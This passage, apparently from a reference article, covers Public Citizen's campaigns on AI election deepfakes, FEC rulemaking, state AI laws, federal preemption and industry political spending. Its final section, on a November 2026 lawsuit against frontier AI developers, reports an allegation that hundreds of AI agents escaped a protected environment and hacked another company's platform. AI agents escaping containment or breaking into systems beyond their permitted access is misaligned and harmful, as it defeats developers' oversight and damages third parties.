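Cooksey was less convincing when he cited several pending bills on AI in elections as evidence that the FEC did not yet have the power to act. Two of those bills would apply to any person, while the petition concerned only candidates and their agents. Congress would need a new law to reach everyone else even if the FEC could already act against candidates. Public Citizen admitted that its proposed rule would not stop outside groups, but said that many of the abuses so far in the 2024 campaign had come from candidates.

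Opponents also objected on free speech grounds. In answering Dickerson, Weissman relied on the Supreme Court's distinction between fraud, which it does not protect, and many other false statements, which it does. The comment added a practical reason to treat deepfakes differently from ordinary lies, which is that a candidate can correct a false claim about her views, but against a deepfake she can only deny something voters believe they saw.

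The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, worried that the difficulty of telling parody from misrepresentation would discourage lawful speech. Public Citizen's exception for parody partly addresses this concern, but a satirist still could not be sure in advance that the commissioners would recognize a work as parody. The safe course would be to add a label, which might spoil the joke.

Cooksey thought the danger was mostly theoretical and as old as doctored photographs. His example was a composite picture, circulated by Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff in 1950, that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognised the picture as a fake, yet Tydings lost his seat. Cooksey offered this as a reason for calm, but it could as easily support Public Citizen's point that exposing a fake may not undo the damage.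 The picture may also have had little to do with the defeat.

### The decision of September 2024

On 8 August 2024 the three Republican commissioners circulated a draft that would dispose of the petition. The FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) agenda shows that the commissioners then postponed the matter twice.

During the delay, Donald Trump posted AI-generated images in which the singer Taylor Swift and her fans appeared to endorse him for president. Gilbert, who had become co-president the month before, responded the next day in Public Citizen's *Trump’s Taylor Swift Deepfakes Are (Yet Another) Reminder of Urgent Need*, calling the images an example of AI's power to create misinformation that "deceives and defrauds voters".

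Gilbert repeated the statement in an email that asked supporters to sign a message to the FEC. She warned them that the agency might reject the petition, which she summarised as a request to require labels on political deepfakes. Her summary was loose, because the petition covered only deceptive deepfakes by federal candidates and their agents, who could avoid breaking the law by labelling them.

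On 10 September two Democrats and two Republicans proposed a compromise. The FEC would close the petition without a new regulation and issue an interpretive rule, a statement of how an agency understands existing law. Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues (2024), in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, called § 30124 "technology neutral", meaning that it applies whether a person commits the fraud with AI, a forged signature or any other means. They also stated in the draft that the interpretive rule would not bind the FEC or the public.

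The commissioners voted on 19 September. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, report a vote of 3 to 1 against making new rules, with two abstentions, and votes of 5 to 1 both for closing the petition and for the interpretive rule. Both writers are lawyers at a firm that had filed a comment stressing the statute's limits. Weintraub was the only commissioner to oppose the interpretive rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

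The interpretive rule settled a point that hardly anyone disputed. The RNC had objected that a deepfake of an opponent might not be fraudulent misrepresentation at all, whatever the technology, and the commissioners left that question to future cases. The Regulatory Review reports that Weintraub wanted the commission to explain how to identify this kind of fraud and what part disclaimers should play. *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024) defended the compromise as a bipartisan clarification before the election. The two commissioners called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped that Congress would do more.

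In Public Citizen's *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable*, Weissman said the FEC had adopted "a compromised position", and Gilbert called its wait-and-see approach "both spineless and shameful". She acknowledged that the agency had reaffirmed that election fraud is unacceptable in any medium, but said this was "not action" and "not enough".

Gilbert also blamed the FEC for taking more than a year. Weintraub agreed that a faster commission could have had a rule in place before the November election. While the petition was pending, Lindenbaum had told OpenSecrets that a rule would probably come too late for the 2024 race.

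### Analysis: two fake images and the statute

The FEC had not considered any enforcement case involving AI when it closed the petition, so how § 30124 applies to particular deepfakes is a matter of analysis. That analysis gives quite different results for two examples from the 2024 campaign.

In June 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, released a video with fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former federal infectious disease official. Public Citizen asked the campaign to take it down. The campaign presumably hoped to turn voters against Trump, although the Institute for Free Speech argued that viewers would need too much background knowledge to see the hug as damaging.

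It is harder to say that the campaign spoke or acted for Trump, because it posted the images as its own attack on him and did not claim to represent him. Under the RNC's reading of the statute, DeSantis's campaign spoke only for itself and broke no law, while under Public Citizen's, it acted "for" Trump by making him appear to act. The requested rule would have adopted Public Citizen's reading and covered the images, unless the campaign had labelled them or had not meant to deceive anyone. A court might then have had to decide whether the statute allows such a rule.

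The Swift images are a simpler case. Trump was a federal candidate, but the singer he misrepresented was not, and the images did not present her as speaking for a rival candidate or party, so the ban on candidates does not apply. If the false endorsement hurt Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, Trump still did not pretend to speak for her. The fundraising ban does not apply either, because Trump was promoting himself, not posing as someone else's representative to collect money.

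The requested rule would not have changed this result, because it covered only the misrepresentation of "other candidates or political parties". Gilbert was right that the images could deceive voters, but they were not the kind of fraud that § 30124 bans. Her email used them to win support for a petition that would not have covered them. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would be a better fit because it would give people a right to control AI imitations of their voice and likeness.

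Section 30124 also doesn't cover one of the petition's own examples. Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago in 2023, complained that a fake news outlet on Twitter had used a clone of his voice to make him seem to condone police brutality. The section doesn't cover mayoral candidates or news outlets, real or fake. A state law could cover both, and Public Citizen had drafted a model state law by October 2023.

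## State AI laws, federal preemption and industry money, 2025 to 2026

Public Citizen's model law on election deepfakes was the first of several AI bills it offered to state legislators. Ilana Beller, its director of state AI governance and technology, runs this work, and J.B. Branch has the equivalent job for federal policy. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies called in 2026 for more government spending to counter AI-enabled cyberattacks, Branch wrote Public Citizen's response, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*. Weissman often speaks for the organisation on AI as a whole. Gilbert's main statement on AI in these two years was about the industry's election spending, a subject close to her earlier work.

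### Model bills for the states

Beller's method starts with a model bill, a ready-made text that deals with one harm. She and her colleagues look for a legislator of either party to sponsor it, help adapt the wording to the state's law, and support the sponsor with research and testimony. They also keep public trackers of similar bills so legislators can see what other states have passed. Republican sponsors are valuable because Republicans controlled more than half of the state legislatures in 2025.

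Beller (2025), in *Regulating AI in the States*, counted five model bills. Public Citizen's *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* now has seven. Four address election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes made without consent, chatbots that people may mistake for human professionals, and insurers' use of AI to refuse health coverage. Two would protect children from manipulative chatbots and from toys that contain them, and the last covers smart glasses that could identify passers-by. Each bill's narrow scope helps it pass, since a legislator who opposes a general AI law may still vote to ban fake nude images of real people.

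Ilana Beller has been directly involved in passing more than 45 state AI laws, according to her Public Citizen staff biography. How much credit she deserves is unclear, because involvement could mean anything from drafting a bill to sending a letter. In early 2024 Public Citizen listed five states that had passed bills on election deepfakes, but two of them, California and Texas, had first acted in 2019, well before its campaign. Most other states with such laws passed them in 2024 or later. That timing is consistent with the campaign having had an effect, but deepfakes were in the news by then and some legislators would have acted anyway.

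### What the deepfake laws require

By June 2026, 31 states had passed laws on election deepfakes. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) reports that 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even if they were labeled. Laws in 29 states were still in effect. Courts had struck down California's and Hawaii's on First Amendment grounds, as Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*.

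Louisiana's June 2026 law requires a clear AI warning on campaign advertisements that show a candidate doing something that never happened. Anyone who omits the warning and deceives voters can face a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison, or both. The law exempts advertisements about federal candidates, so it leaves open the gap that Public Citizen had asked the FEC to close.

In Maryland, labelling a deepfake is not a defence. But prosecutors must show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing someone's vote, and that the deepfake harmed, or was meant to harm, a voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define that harm, and misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically qualify. The maximum sentence is five years.

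Satirists brought the California and Hawaii cases. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued California in 2024, and the satirical website the Babylon Bee challenged Hawaii's law the next year. The judge in Kohls's case objected that California's label would fill the whole screen and obscure the joke. Public Citizen had tried to avoid this problem in its FEC petition by exempting parody. Neither ruling binds courts in other states. X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued in 2025 over Minnesota's ban, but the ban was still in effect in June 2026.

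The laws' effect on what voters see is less clear. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI in that election cycle, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten had no AI disclosure. Many of those may have been legal, because the count includes harmless uses of AI and advertisements in states without a law.

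Labels also have a limited effect on people who see them. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts, but labels that only identified an image as AI-made did little to reduce people's willingness to share it. The results on belief fit fairly well with Gilbert's 2023 argument that a label would tell voters the events never happened, but a labelled fake may still spread.

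### The ten-year moratorium

Congress often preempts, or overrides, state laws by putting a federal standard in their place. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years without setting a federal standard to replace them.

The moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, with few exceptions. It resembled the policy riders that Gilbert's coalition opposes. Senate Republicans had to fit it into reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but allows only provisions that affect the budget. They therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. A state that took a share of a new $500 million fund would have to suspend its AI laws.

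In June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats, asked Congress to drop the provision. Beller supported them in Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*, calling the moratorium "a slap in the face" to legislators who had worked across party lines. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation also objected, according to *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the wording would block lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by AI systems.

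On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The moratorium had less opposition than the margin suggests. Blackburn had negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, and then withdrawn from the deal. Cruz voted for removal once it was clear he would lose.

### Preemption after the Senate vote

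Republicans soon returned to preemption. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language. According to Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*, they considered adding it to the annual defence bill, while the White House considered an executive order. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, but President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025.

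Trump's order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration found too burdensome. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since that month. In late November 2026 it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

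Colorado had passed a broad law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, as did the Justice Department, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). xAI argued that the law's key terms were unconstitutionally vague and that Colorado was regulating development work in other states. Colorado replaced the law with a lighter one. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration* reports that enforcement was on hold while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction and the state's attorney general wrote the detailed rules.

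Trump also proposed an AI policy framework for Congress to turn into law. Weissman said it would "effectively mean no U.S. regulation of AI at all", with one narrow exception (MLex, *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*).

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next proposal, a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Public Citizen joined more than 130 groups in asking congressional leaders to reject the draft.

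Congress had not preempted state AI laws when Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A federal standard might not end the dispute, because Public Citizen wants a law that guarantees minimum protections and lets states go further, while companies that complain about conflicting rules would gain little from a law that left the state rules in place.

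### The argument about a patchwork

Supporters of preemption point out that companies sell AI products nationally, so a developer may have to follow every state's rules at once. A large company can afford the lawyers this requires, but a start-up may not be able to. One big state can also set policy for the whole country, because developers would rather build a single product that meets the strictest law. Supporters add that these costs would slow American companies down and help China.

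Branch answered them in 2025 in a statement to a House subcommittee, Public Citizen's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*. Branch wrote that AI companies were thriving under state laws, citing valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and $61.5 billion for Anthropic, and dismissed the race with China as an excuse for avoiding scrutiny. Branch also warned that preemption would create a vacuum, because Congress had no federal bill ready to replace the state laws.

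The valuations are weak evidence about the effect of state laws, because many of those laws were narrow, Colorado's had not taken effect, and OpenAI's success is a poor guide to what a small company can afford. The point about a regulatory vacuum is much stronger, since a company that wants one clear set of rules has a good reason to ask for a federal law, but not for ten years with hardly any rules.

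Public Citizen and its allies also deny that state AI laws form a patchwork. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic state representative in Michigan, said in late 2025 that states everywhere were banning the same things, such as sexual images made without consent and deliberately deceiving voters. The June 2026 letter, quoted in Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, described the few laws that had passed as "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting".

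That description is fair for the laws on sexual deepfakes but less so for those on election deepfakes, since a labelled advertisement that is legal in Louisiana could be a crime in Maryland. States have also started to pass broader laws. Connecticut's, signed in May 2026, covers AI companions, AI tools in employment, and whistleblowers at companies developing the most advanced models. Beller's model bills may reduce the differences between states that adopt them, but she also offers to tailor each bill to a state's needs, which could make the laws less alike.

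### Gilbert on Leading the Future

In August 2025 a group of AI companies, investors and entrepreneurs announced Leading the Future, a super PAC with $100 million for state and federal races. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group says it wants a single national policy on AI. Its leaders said it would counter people who wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, which they argued would keep American workers from benefiting from US leadership in AI.

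Gilbert responded the same week in Public Citizen's *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*. She called the cryptocurrency industry's spending in the 2024 elections "successful moneyed corporate corruption". She said other technology companies had learned from it that "big spending in politics pays off in lax regulation and faster-moving legislation". She proposed reforming money in politics and did not discuss what the AI rules should be.

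She was right that the AI group was following the cryptocurrency industry's example. Andreessen Horowitz had also funded Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, and Josh Vlasto, who advised Fairshake, became one of the leaders of Leading the Future.

It is harder to establish whether the cryptocurrency money produced the results its donors wanted. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. They spent about $40 million of that against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the banking committee and was sceptical of the industry, and he lost. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, one of Fairshake's largest donors, and in July Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

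But Trump had campaigned as a friend of cryptocurrency and chose the SEC's new leadership, and Brown was running in a state that Trump won easily. The 18 Senate Democrats who voted for the stablecoin bill are better evidence for Gilbert's claim, since they had less reason to follow Trump and may have feared becoming Fairshake's next target. This evidence doesn't support the word "corruption" unless she used it broadly, as campaigners often do, to mean that money distorts what legislators pay attention to.

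Leading the Future has had less success so far. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, yet Congress did not pass preemption that year or the next. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis of the midterms, the publication Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. The industry was also divided, with Anthropic giving $20 million to a rival organisation that supports AI safeguards.

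These results suggest that heavy spending does not reliably pay off. It could still deter legislators from proposing AI bills, because they do not want to attract a super PAC's attention. In November 2025 Public Citizen claimed more broadly that $1.1 billion in political spending by large technology companies was fuelling the attacks on state AI laws. Most of the attacks had failed by the end of 2026, although the companies may have persuaded Trump to keep trying.

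### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking the court to stop them from developing more advanced AI. The other plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the plaintiffs.

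The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful under this statute if it violates some other law, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce rules found elsewhere. The nonprofits object to five practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

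- developing AI that improves itself
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of the public.

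A private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models. This argument could plausibly give them standing, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a medical association in 2023.

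Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It then cites AI executives' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

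The hacking allegations are the most promising part of the case because breaking into computers is already illegal, though the companies may argue they never intended it. It will be harder to show that developing artificial general intelligence is unlawful, because no statute forbids it. The executives' warnings may prove they knew of a danger, but a prediction about future models is not itself a violation. A judge may also hesitate to halt much of an industry under a general consumer law.

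The nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying new models. Florida had made a narrower request in September, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By 13 November, no company had filed an answer and no judge had ruled.

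Weissman was Public Citizen's spokesman on the case, and Gilbert has made no known statement of her own about it. She may have helped write an appeal to supporters that Sommer (2026) reposted on social media. The appeal describes the goal as a pause until there are enforceable safety standards, and it introduces Weissman's comments as the words of "one of us (Robert)". That phrase implies at least two authors, and Gilbert, as his co-president, is the most likely second one, but the reposted text is unsigned.
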